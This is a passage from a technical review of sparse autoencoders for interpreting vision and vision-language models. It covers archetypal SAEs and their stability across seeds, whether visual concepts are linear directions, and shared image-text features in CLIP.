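| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.34% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.89 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.43% | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.38 |
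| Convex NMF | 55.48% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.65 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE matched the stability of the older methods and gave up only 0.18 percentage points of $R^2$ compared with TopK.

### Two benchmarks for the features themselves

A dictionary can be stable and still wrong, so Fel and colleagues added two tests of whether features match something known. The first takes the last-layer weights $v_c$ for each class and finds the feature closest to them:

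$$\text{Plausibility}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max_j\ \cos(v_c,d_j),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With about 32,000 features and $\delta=1$, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.56 on ConvNeXt, 0.62 on ResNet50 and 0.50 on a vision transformer. TopK scored 0.17, 0.31 and 0.29. The advantage depends on size, since with 512 features on ConvNeXt the same archetypal SAE scored 0.12 and TopK 0.17. Part of it may also come from the centroids. Images of one class often form a cluster, and a classifier's weights for that class tend to point towards the cluster.

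The second test uses twelve sets of collages. Each collage shows four objects of different kinds, such as gems or flowers. Each set contains between 9 and 20 kinds of object, and the SAE has the same number of features. For each kind, the test picks the feature and threshold that best predict whether an object of that kind is in the image. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

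With 20 kinds of object, each kind is missing from 80% of collages, so a detector that never fires is right 80% of the time, and with nine kinds it is right 56% of the time. So TopK's 81% is a weak result, and the archetypal SAE's lead matters more than it seems from the raw percentages. But the test gives every method the true number of concepts, which nobody knows for a real network.

### How much of the gain comes by construction

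The published code for archetypal SAEs starts each feature at the centroid with the same number, with no shift. If two runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries are identical before training begins, and their stability is exactly 1. Ordinary SAEs start from different random directions, so two runs score high only if training moves them toward the same features.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the effect of this shared start from the effect of the constraint. They used the example that Fel and colleagues distribute with their code, DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, and gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same centroids as its starting features. They report distances, converted here to stability:

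| SAE | Starting features | Stability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.567 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | shared centroids | 0.757 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK | shared centroids | 0.932 | 0.570 |

In this test, the shared start alone raised stability by 0.365. Adding the archetypal constraint then lowered stability by 0.175 and slightly worsened reconstruction.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training an archetypal SAE from random starting features, but only on Pythia-160M. The mean cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run rose from 0.12 to about 0.65 over 50 million tokens. An ordinary TopK SAE converged faster, reaching about 0.83.

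This is strong evidence about the cause of the gain but weaker evidence about its size at full scale. The image experiment covers one class, uses the example's default settings and reconstructs much less of the variance than the full DINOv2 experiment. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat the two benchmarks, so it is unknown whether an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids would do as well on them. They also proposed a competing remedy, *Aligned Training* (2026), which ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction and improved agreement across seeds on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

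A second possible source of inflated scores is that archetypal features resemble one another. If all features in both dictionaries pointed in nearly the same direction, any pairing would score close to 1. The coherence of 0.973 means that the two most similar features are only 13 degrees apart, but that describes a single pair. The *stable rank* describes the whole dictionary:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2},$$

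the total squared length of all the features divided by the largest amount that lies along any one direction. It is 1 if all features are parallel. A value of 5.89 means that one direction accounts for 1/5.89, or 17%, of the total, compared with 0.7% for TopK's 141.6. If all features have length 1, a typical archetypal feature has a cosine of about 0.41 with this common direction, and a typical TopK feature about 0.08.

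A common direction could be the average activation. Brzozowski and Chung found a mean cosine of 0.298 between pairs of DINOv2 centroids, which fell to almost zero when they subtracted the average. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the activations, which would have removed this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. If the published scores came from that code, the offset raised them somewhat. The offset alone cannot explain a score of 0.927, because two otherwise unrelated features that each have a cosine of 0.41 with the common direction have a cosine of only about 0.17 with each other.

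Near-duplicate features also raise the stability score in other methods. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a search for the best feature strengths for each activation, much as Olshausen and Field had done. On CLIP, one version had a stability of 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. When they penalised similar features that fire together, one duplicate remained and the score fell to 0.78. Their full method still averaged 0.84 across two image models and two language models, compared with about 0.71 for six types of SAE, but it needs more computation than an ordinary SAE.

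### The case for archetypal features

Fel and colleagues published before this critique, but parts of their argument are relevant to it. They regard the low stable rank as a merit. Between two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, they prefer the one with more structure, because groups of related features may reveal broader concepts. The dictionary also uses more than six dimensions. Its effective rank, which takes all directions into account, was 310, compared with 372 for TopK.

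They also argue that features should stay close to real data, because a direction unrelated to any activation may not correspond to anything the network does. Archetypal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their nearest real activation, compared with 0.45 for TopK features. This difference doesn't depend on comparing runs, but the constraint largely guarantees it, so it isn't independent evidence that the features are the right ones.

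They also prove an upper bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. For two runs on identical data $A$ with $k$ features, it becomes

$$\|D-D'\|_F\le 2\sqrt{k}\,\|A\|_F .$$

The bound doesn't shrink to zero even though the data are the same. Any two dictionaries made of averages of the data satisfy it, however different they are, so it doesn't predict whether training with two different seeds will find the same features.

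A fixed start is still useful in practice because people who rerun the method get nearly the same dictionary. But that kind of agreement isn't evidence about the network. PCA also returns the same directions every time, yet in the ICE study people found its concepts the hardest to recognise.

Agreement between runs with different random seeds is more informative. In 16 synthetic settings where Choi and colleagues knew the true features, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds tended to match those features more closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

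### More data, and subspaces that recur

The most detailed evidence on which features recur comes from language models. Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the 500-million-token reference rose from 2% to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference by then, so an SAE can reconstruct well while its features are still changing. In two of the three example pairs, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries (both are feature 2782, for instance). This is unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably shared a starting point, and agreement between independent runs could be lower.

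More training does not remove the problem entirely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of runs. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off near 8%.

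The unstable features fired less often, tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, and contributed little to reconstruction. But together they occupied a similar *subspace* (a region with fewer dimensions than the whole space) in each run, so they were not random. The main directions of one run's subspace described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of its own run.

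Two training runs can find different features that span the same plane. For example, one run may find features at 0 and 90 degrees, and another at 45 and 135 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, but doesn't establish that it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

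Nobody has repeated this analysis on an image model. In the closest work, Choi and colleagues grouped CLIP features by direction and compared the groups' average directions across seeds. With their own method, agreement was essentially perfect for groups of about 192 features and fell to 0.88 for groups of three. So for images too, broad regions of the space seem to recur more reliably than fine distinctions.

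### Relying on a named feature

Suppose an engineer uses a CLIP feature that fires on weapons to flag images. The feature is a fixed direction in a saved dictionary, so it will keep working as well as it did in testing as long as CLIP and the dictionary stay the same. If the engineer retrains the SAE, though, the feature may move, split or disappear, and its name, threshold and test results don't carry over.

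Failing to find a weapon feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear and accurate descriptions. Two runs also shared fewer features when the dictionaries were larger, which is a concern for image dictionaries with tens of thousands of features.

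A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that retraining would find it again. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

The most direct check is to train several SAEs from different random starts and report how well the particular feature matches across them, since a dictionary's average match is a poor guide to any one feature. The usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is lenient for this purpose. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two "matching" features, so about half of one feature's squared length can be orthogonal to the other, and steering with each may have different effects. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those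 that recurred most often. On GPT-2, after brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features.

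## Whether visual concepts are directions

An SAE gives every feature a single direction, so its features match a network's concepts only if the network represents each concept along a direction of its own. People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims of this kind: that a linear readout can detect a concept, that adding a vector can change it, or that activations are sums of concept directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, reduced it to an exact definition, which Fel, Wang and colleagues then used for DINOv2. An activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates satisfies the hypothesis if

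$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,d_i$$

for directions $d_i$ of length 1, under three conditions:

1. There are many more directions than dimensions: $n\gg d$.
2. Any two directions are nearly perpendicular: $|d_i\cdot d_j|\le\varepsilon$ for all $i\ne j$, with a small $\varepsilon$.
3. Few concepts are active at once: at most $K$ of the $z_i$ are non-zero, with $K\ll n$.

The conditions depend on one another. When there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, which causes interference. Fel, Wang and colleagues searched numerically for the best arrangement of 32,000 directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions and reduced the largest overlap to 0.066. With eight concepts active at strength 1, the reading of an absent concept would be off by at most 8 × 0.066 = 0.53, and usually by much less, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

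### The three conditions in DINOv2

The researchers chose the size of DINOv2's dictionary, 32,000 features, so it is no evidence for the first condition. Position shows why counting concepts is difficult. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell which of the 256 grid positions a patch token came from. In early layers the classifiers were almost always right, and their directions for the different positions spread over many dimensions. After layer 8 their accuracy fell sharply, and by the last layers the directions lay close to a plane, so position was represented by something like two coordinates, horizontal and vertical. A dictionary could still assign a feature to each of many positions, but these features would represent values of two quantities rather than separate concepts.

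The evidence supports the second condition least. Among 32,000 random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.2. Training started from random directions and increased the overlaps, whereas it should have reduced them if the ideal arrangement suited the data. Most pairs stayed close to perpendicular, but a minority of features formed tight clusters, and the 100 most important features for any one task resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did.

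Some of this overlap comes from the method, because the dictionary is archetypal, and archetypal features had higher coherence than TopK features in the 2,000-feature comparison. But even TopK's 0.73 is far above the roughly 0.18 expected from 2,000 random directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that features also cluster because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE reduces its error most by placing many features close to those directions. If so, the clusters partly reflect the training loss rather than how the network arranges its concepts.

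A few pairs of features point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as left and right, or white shirts and black shirts. A cosine of −1 violates the condition as badly as a duplicate feature would. Each pair may still be a single concept, because an SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative. If the network represents lightness along one axis, with dark at the negative end, the SAE needs two features to describe it.

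The researchers also chose the sparsity level, an average of eight features per token. The three position features that are active throughout the dataset are a small exception to the third condition. Fel, Wang and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the cloud formed by one image's patch tokens. A few principal components account for most of the variation within an image, and when the researchers coloured each patch by the first three, the colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects. Position corresponds mainly to the third to fifth components, and the pattern remained after the researchers removed the position directions.

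Fel, Wang and colleagues take this smoothness as a hint that tokens interpolate between landmarks. It is weak evidence against sparse directions, because neighbouring patches usually show similar things, and a sparse code whose strengths change gradually would also look smooth. They decline to say that their results contradict the linear representation hypothesis.

### Curves, colours and parts

The orientation of a curve returns to its starting point after a full turn. The simplest way to represent it is a circle in a plane, with the activation (cos θ, sin θ) for a curve at angle θ. Two coordinates that can be negative describe this exactly. A non-negative dictionary that may use only one feature at a time has to cut the circle into slices. With evenly spaced features, it does this well:

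| Features | Width of each slice | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 82% |
| 8 | 45° | 95% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 98.7% |

Each extra slice improves the reconstruction a little, so training can push a large dictionary toward ever finer slices. This happened to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a toy circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). These finer slices may take up features that could have represented rarer concepts.

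Gorton's curve features in InceptionV1 look like such slices. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) re-examined them in *Structuring Sparsity* with a *block-sparse featurizer*, an SAE whose features are grouped into blocks. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest overall strength and lets the coordinates inside each block take any value, positive or negative. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the curve rotated through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop, which they split into circles that wind once, twice, three times and so on. The first three circles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Enough circles can describe any closed loop, but a random baseline looked quite different.

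On the circle that winds twice, a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees fall at the same point, and orientations 90 degrees apart fall at opposite points. This may explain another of DINOv2's opposite pairs, vertical and horizontal lines, which would then be two points on a circle rather than the two ends of an axis.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also applied their method to DINOv3. Blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when up to 16 were available. The researchers compared blocks with single directions by counting the bits needed to describe an activation, including the reconstruction error. Blocks needed fewer bits at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, which supports the idea that the directions within a block belong together. Much of the saving is in the bits that identify what is active. Picking 24 directions out of 30,000 takes about 278 bits, while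 picking 8 three-dimensional blocks out of 10,000 takes about 91.

A colour between red and orange causes a different problem. Suppose hue is also a circle, with a red feature at 0 degrees and an orange one at 30. For a hue at 15 degrees, an SAE with one active feature can use only one of them, and its description switches from red to orange as the hue crosses that midpoint. With two active features, it reconstructs the colour exactly, with both at a strength of 0.52. But a patch that contains some red and some orange could produce the same two strengths, so we can't tell from the code whether there is one colour or two.

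Vision models seem to represent colour by degrees. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared eleven image encoders with graded human judgements of colour and found moderate agreement (for example, 0.58 for a DINOv2 model and 0.56 for a CLIP model on pictures of shaded spheres). *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found one axis for intensity and two for hue in the network that compresses images for Stable Diffusion. However, they used uniformly coloured patches, and one of the hue axes also carried information about shape.

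Sparse decomposition can fuse a part with its whole if the part never appears without it, just as it can fuse parrots with snow if every parrot in the training images appears in snow. Suppose "rabbit" is the direction (1, 0), "ear" is (0, 1), and every ear in the training images belongs to a rabbit. An ear patch then has the activation (1, 1), and the sparsity penalty is lower for one fused "rabbit ear" feature with strength 1.41 than for the two correct features with a total strength of 2. The general rabbit feature then stops firing on ears, which is an example of absorption.

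### Signed features and matching pursuit

The simplest remedy for opposite pairs is to allow negative strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that the ReLU and TopK encoders amount to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm with an added rule that strengths cannot be negative. Dropping that rule gives their encoder. If $u$ holds the strengths before selection, then

$$z_i=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

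At $K=2$, TopK would reduce strengths of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.8 to 0.9 and 0.2, while AbsTopK would keep 0.9 and −0.8 because it ranks strengths by absolute value. In tests on four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at most sparsity levels. One of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

Zhu and colleagues did not test image models. A signed feature would suit white and black, but "rabbit" has no natural opposite, so the SAE could use the negative side for an unrelated concept. That would bring back the polysemantic units SAEs were meant to replace. A signed axis also doesn't solve the problem of the circle, because a code limited to one active feature would still have to divide the circle into segments.

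Costa and colleagues address hierarchies. They start from the idea that concepts at different levels are perpendicular, while concepts at the same level, such as rabbit and hare, may overlap. An ordinary encoder handles this badly because it computes all strengths at once. Take three directions:

$$\text{rabbit}=(1,0,0),\qquad \text{hare}=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0),\qquad \text{ear}=(0,0,1).$$

A patch with rabbit at strength 2 and ear at strength 1 has the activation (2, 0, 1). Its inner products with the rabbit, hare and ear directions are 2, 1.6 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two features with the largest inner products will select rabbit and hare, and miss the ear.

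Their *MP-SAE* uses matching pursuit, an older sparse-coding algorithm, as its encoder:

1. Find the feature with the largest inner product with the activation. Here it is rabbit, at 2.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1).
3. Repeat with the residual. Hare now scores 0 and ear scores 1, so the encoder picks ear and nothing remains.

The activation is still a weighted sum of directions, but each concept no longer has to be detectable by a single linear readout, because the choice of the second direction depends on the first.

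Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree of 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs pulled the children towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but made siblings look like opposites. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation unless siblings overlapped heavily. On DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a label-trained transformer, it also reached a higher $R^2$ than the other SAEs at similar sparsity. MP-SAE's more careful search for strengths should improve reconstruction whatever the geometry, so the higher $R^2$ doesn't show that those networks store concepts in trees. The search also has to run one step at a time, and an early wrong choice can lead to more wrong choices later.

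### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a larger change, based on how attention works. For each token, an attention head averages *value vectors*, one from each token, using positive weights that sum to 1. The result therefore lies in the *convex hull* of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the *Minkowski sum* of their convex hulls, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each hull.

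For a small case, suppose that one head averages over cat (1, 1) and rabbit (3, 1), and another over white (0, 1) and brown (0, 3). A token that is three-quarters rabbit and half brown gets

$$\tfrac14(1,1)+\tfrac34(3,1)+\tfrac12(0,1)+\tfrac12(0,3)=(2.5,\,3).$$

Every possible output lies in the square with corners at white cat (1, 2), white rabbit (3, 2), brown cat (1, 4) and brown rabbit (3, 4).

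The *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis* generalises this picture. It groups a large set of landmark points, or *archetypes* $a_j$, into tiles $T_1,T_2,\dots$, and describes an activation as

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in T_i}w_{j}\,a_j,\qquad w_{j}\ge0,\quad \sum_{j\in T_i}w_{j}=1 \text{ for each } i\in S,$$

where $S$ is a small set of active tiles. A reddish orange is a point partway between two archetypes of one tile, whereas red and blue in separate tiles could both be fully present. Concepts are landmarks and regions, and their strengths have an upper limit.

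The argument from attention is exact but supports only part of the hypothesis. Value vectors are computed from each image, so the corners of the regions change from one image to the next, but the hypothesis requires archetypes that are fixed across images. Attention's output is also only one contribution to the residual stream.

The hypothesis predicts that steering has a natural stopping point. Pushing the token above towards "rabbit" moves it right from (2.5, 3) to the edge of the square at (3, 3), where it is fully rabbit. Pushing it further, to (5, 3), puts it outside the square, where no mixture can lie. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths. They did not test this with steering experiments, and ordinary disruption from out-of-distribution activations would look similar.

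They call their evidence preliminary, and each of the three tests has a weakness:

- Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close. The second result is nearly guaranteed, because those paths pass through real tokens. The first fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different tiles, since a straight line between two points of a single Minkowski sum never leaves it.
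- Weighted averages of ten archetypes per image reconstructed tokens at least as well as the SAE. But they fitted those archetypes to each image separately, whereas the SAE's dictionary had to serve all images. The test also used a single tile, so it didn't check whether several tiles add up.
- After clustering, archetypes fell into groups that were active together, as tiles would be. Fel, Wang and colleagues note that other geometries could produce such patterns.

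Even if the hypothesis is true, activations alone may not reveal the tiles. The square would be the same whether its width of 2 came from one cat-to-rabbit tile or from two tiles of width 1. The tiles can also have different shapes. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so the same activations would fit two concepts with three extremes each or three concepts with two extremes each. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the choice, because these show which vectors the network averaged.

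### How well single directions still work

Linear dictionaries work nonetheless. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues estimated how precise activations must be for different tasks by coarsening DINOv3's activations step by step. Classification and segmentation lost little accuracy until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. By that standard, the DINOv2 dictionary, with an $R^2$ just over 0.88, is good enough for the first two tasks and slightly short for the third, although an SAE's errors may do more harm than coarsening does. The bird edits of Stevens and colleagues also show that changing a single direction can have the predicted effect.

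An SAE can reconstruct a curved concept well, as the sliced circle shows. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry, but may spread it over many features. They tested five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where days of the week form a loop and colours form a curved surface of hue and lightness. No small group of features covered a whole shape. Each feature responded to one stretch of it, and these stretches overlapped heavily. Slicing could also explain some of the instability between training runs, since two runs can cut the same circle in different places and both be right.

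A rabbit detector can work with a crude description of a rabbit, but someone who wants to read or set a hue, an orientation or the direction of light needs all the features that represent it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover these groups after the features had been learned, using which features fire together and which exclude one another. This worked better than grouping features by direction, because features for neighbouring slices of a shape can point in different directions. They regard the method as a workaround, since features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

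## Features shared by images and text

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a single direction could in principle represent a concept in both. A *shared feature* is one dictionary entry that fires on both images of a concept and text about it. A dictionary can instead have two separate entries, one that fires on images and one that tends to fire on their captions. These two entries don't necessarily represent the same concept. For example, a feature for photographs of dogs will often fire alongside a text feature for "park" because people photograph dogs in parks.

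Writing inside images makes this harder. Take a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a wall with the word "dog" painted on it, and the caption "a dog". The first two pass through the image encoder and the third through the text encoder, yet the wall and the caption share a word that the first photograph lacks. CLIP can read to some extent, since PatchSAE's dictionary contained a feature for the printed word "MILK". A feature's responses to the three inputs narrow down what it stands for:

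| Dog photograph | Painted word | Caption | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | – | – | what dogs look like |
| – | fires | fires | the written word "dog" |
| fires | – | fires | dogs, seen or described, but not lettering in images |
| fires | fires | fires | dogs, however the input presents them |

Only the last three rows describe features shared across modalities. The caption "a puppy" would help identify the second kind, because it mentions the animal without using the word. Most of the studies below compare ordinary photographs with captions, which is not enough to distinguish between the last two rows.

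### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors lie in one region of the space and its text vectors in another, a separation known as the *modality gap*. On average, two images are closer to each other than an image is to a piece of text. CLIP's training permits this because it only compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Suppose every image vector is its content $c$ plus a fixed offset $g$, and every text vector is its content $c'$ minus the same offset, with $g$ perpendicular to all content. Then

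$$(c+g)\cdot(c'-g)=c\cdot c'-\|g\|_2^2 .$$

The offset lowers the similarity of every pair by the same amount, so the right caption still comes out on top.

In an SAE trained on both image and text vectors, the gap between them means that sparsity pressure favours separate features for the same concept. For example, the dog photograph might be (0.8, 0.6) and the caption (0.8, −0.6), where the second coordinate holds the offset. A dictionary with a separate entry for each rebuilds either vector with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary with a shared dog feature (1, 0) also needs an "image" feature (0, 1) and a "text" feature (0, −1), so it rebuilds each vector with two features whose strengths total 1.4. Keeping image and text features separate takes 2,000 entries for a thousand concepts instead of 1,002, but SAEs usually have spare capacity.

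*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary *modality-split* if none of its features is ever active for both an image and a text, an extreme that real dictionaries approach but do not reach.

### A dictionary made of words

An early method avoided the problem by fixing the dictionary in advance. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates, and used CLIP's text vectors for them as the directions. SpLiCE then approximates each image vector as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, typically 5 to 20, with non-negative weights. Every feature has a name from the start, and the method requires no training.

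SpLiCE deals with the gap by subtracting the average image vector from images and the average vocabulary vector from words. In the dog example, this turns both vectors into (0.8, 0). Without this step, the method did worse on every measure Bhalla and colleagues tried.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the rebuilt vectors with *zero-shot classification*, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the nearest text vector. Classification was nearly as accurate with the rebuilt vectors as with the originals, but the cosine similarity between the two was poor, often no better than when the vectors were rebuilt from 15,000 random directions. They attribute this to information in CLIP that is unrelated to meaning. Another possibility is that the direction for a concept in images differs from the one for its name, even after centring.

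The method was useful for auditing data. In CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled images, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". In a manual check, at least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. The decomposition of one photograph included the text on a sign, which fits the "painted word" rows of the table. Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this that CLIP gives text in images priority over objects, but that is more than this one example shows.

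### Features that fire on only one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, let the dictionary learn its own directions. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 image and caption vectors from each of four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature they computed a *modality score*:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]} .$$

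A feature scores 1 if it fires only on images and 0 if it fires only on text. A shared feature must score near ½, but such a score doesn't prove that a feature is shared, since one that fired on photographs of dogs and captions about cars could also score ½. In all four models, most features scored near 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total feature strength.

This result probably doesn't depend on the random seed. Five SigLIP2 dictionaries trained with different seeds had an overall stability of only 0.16, but the 512 most-used of each dictionary's 4,096 features had a stability of 0.92 and accounted for about 99% of the activation strength. The unstable features included rare but sensible concepts such as yaks.

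A feature can fire only on images without pointing along the gap between image and text embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each feature's direction to classify inputs as images or text. Many of the strongest features were good classifiers, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were barely better than chance. This happens because an SAE's encoder keeps only the features with the highest values. Suppose a dog feature has a value of 0.50 for dog photographs, 0.45 for dog captions and about 0 for everything else. Its direction is nearly useless for telling images from text, since most images and most captions score about 0. But if a feature needs 0.48 to be kept, only the photographs activate it.

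A feature can therefore fire on one modality and still point in a direction that matters to both. To find pairs of features that link the two, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a *bridge score* for feature $i$ in an image and feature $j$ in its caption:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The score for a pair of features multiplies a measure of how often and how strongly they activate together by the similarity of their directions. Ignoring offsets, the scores for all pairs add up to the average inner product between a rebuilt image vector and its rebuilt caption vector, so each score is that pair's contribution to the match. Even if the "park" feature often activates with the feature for dog photographs, the pair contributes nothing if their directions are perpendicular. A feature can score highly with more than one counterpart. The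 surfboard feature, for example, was linked to a cluster of related descriptions.

### Do image and text directions coincide?

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then measured the angle between corresponding features. For each of 65 human-labelled object categories with at least 50 images and 50 captions, they found the feature in each SAE that best separated examples of the category from other inputs. The average cosine between the two features was 0.489, an angle of about 61 degrees. Each SAE had its own offset, which could absorb a constant shift between image and text vectors, so such a shift probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

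Some of the angle must come from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same data also learn different dictionaries. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same modality and found smaller distances between them than between images and text. The difference between modalities is therefore real, but it is probably smaller than 61 degrees.

If a single direction replaces the two, the best choice lies halfway between them and misses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of each vector's squared length, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. In the dog example, where $\rho=0.28$, the loss is 36%. With the measured average cosine, it would be about 26%.

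Researchers have tried several ways to get shared features despite this. Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty for each captioned pair,

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2},$$

where $z$ and $w$ are the feature strengths for the image and the caption. If both use the same feature at strength 1, the sum is 1.41, and if they use different ones it is 2. During training they also block the same random set of features for both halves of a pair. On CLIP this raised zero-shot accuracy with feature strengths in place of CLIP's vectors from 30% to 37% on ImageNet, and from 66% to 84% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CLIP's own vectors reached 69% and 92%. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any split dictionary for matching pairs can be turned into one with shared features, but their construction adds an entry for every captioned pair. It doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size would do.

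Lee and colleagues leave the directions alone. They train separate SAEs and afterwards pair up the features whose strengths correlate most across captioned images, using the same matching algorithm as in stability tests. They compared this with other methods at equal total size:

| Training | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
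| The same, with an equal-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| The same, with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching features afterwards did much better than the group-sparse penalty at finding captions and about as well at classification, with less reconstruction error. By the definition used here, though, it yields pairs of co-occurring features, and correlation alone cannot rule out matching a "dog" feature with a "leash" feature.

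The equal-energy loss comes from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), which assumes that a shared concept has the same average strength in images and text, and trains an SAE accordingly. Features active on both modalities accounted for all of the match between images and captions, and removing the single-modality features closed the gap between image and text embeddings without loss of performance. This contradicts the view that pairs of single-modality features link images to text. A loss that encourages shared features will find more of them, so the removal experiment is the stronger evidence. The encoder also affects which features are shared. Costa and colleagues report in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that their matching-pursuit SAE accounts for modality-specific content in its first steps and finds features common to images and text in later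 ones. How much the two modalities share in a dictionary thus depends heavily on how the SAE was trained, so a split between image and text features in an ordinary SAE is weak evidence of a split in CLIP.

### Features shared between vision models

A similar question arises for different networks that look at the same image. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP's image encoder and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own SAE encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. At each training step, the method picks one network $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ into feature strengths $Z^{(i)}$, and tries to rebuild the activations of all three:

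$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j}\big\|A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\|_F .$$

Feature 12 therefore has three directions, one per network, and it fires on the same inputs in all three. Comparing the directions across networks would be meaningless, because coordinates in one network have no fixed relation to those in another.

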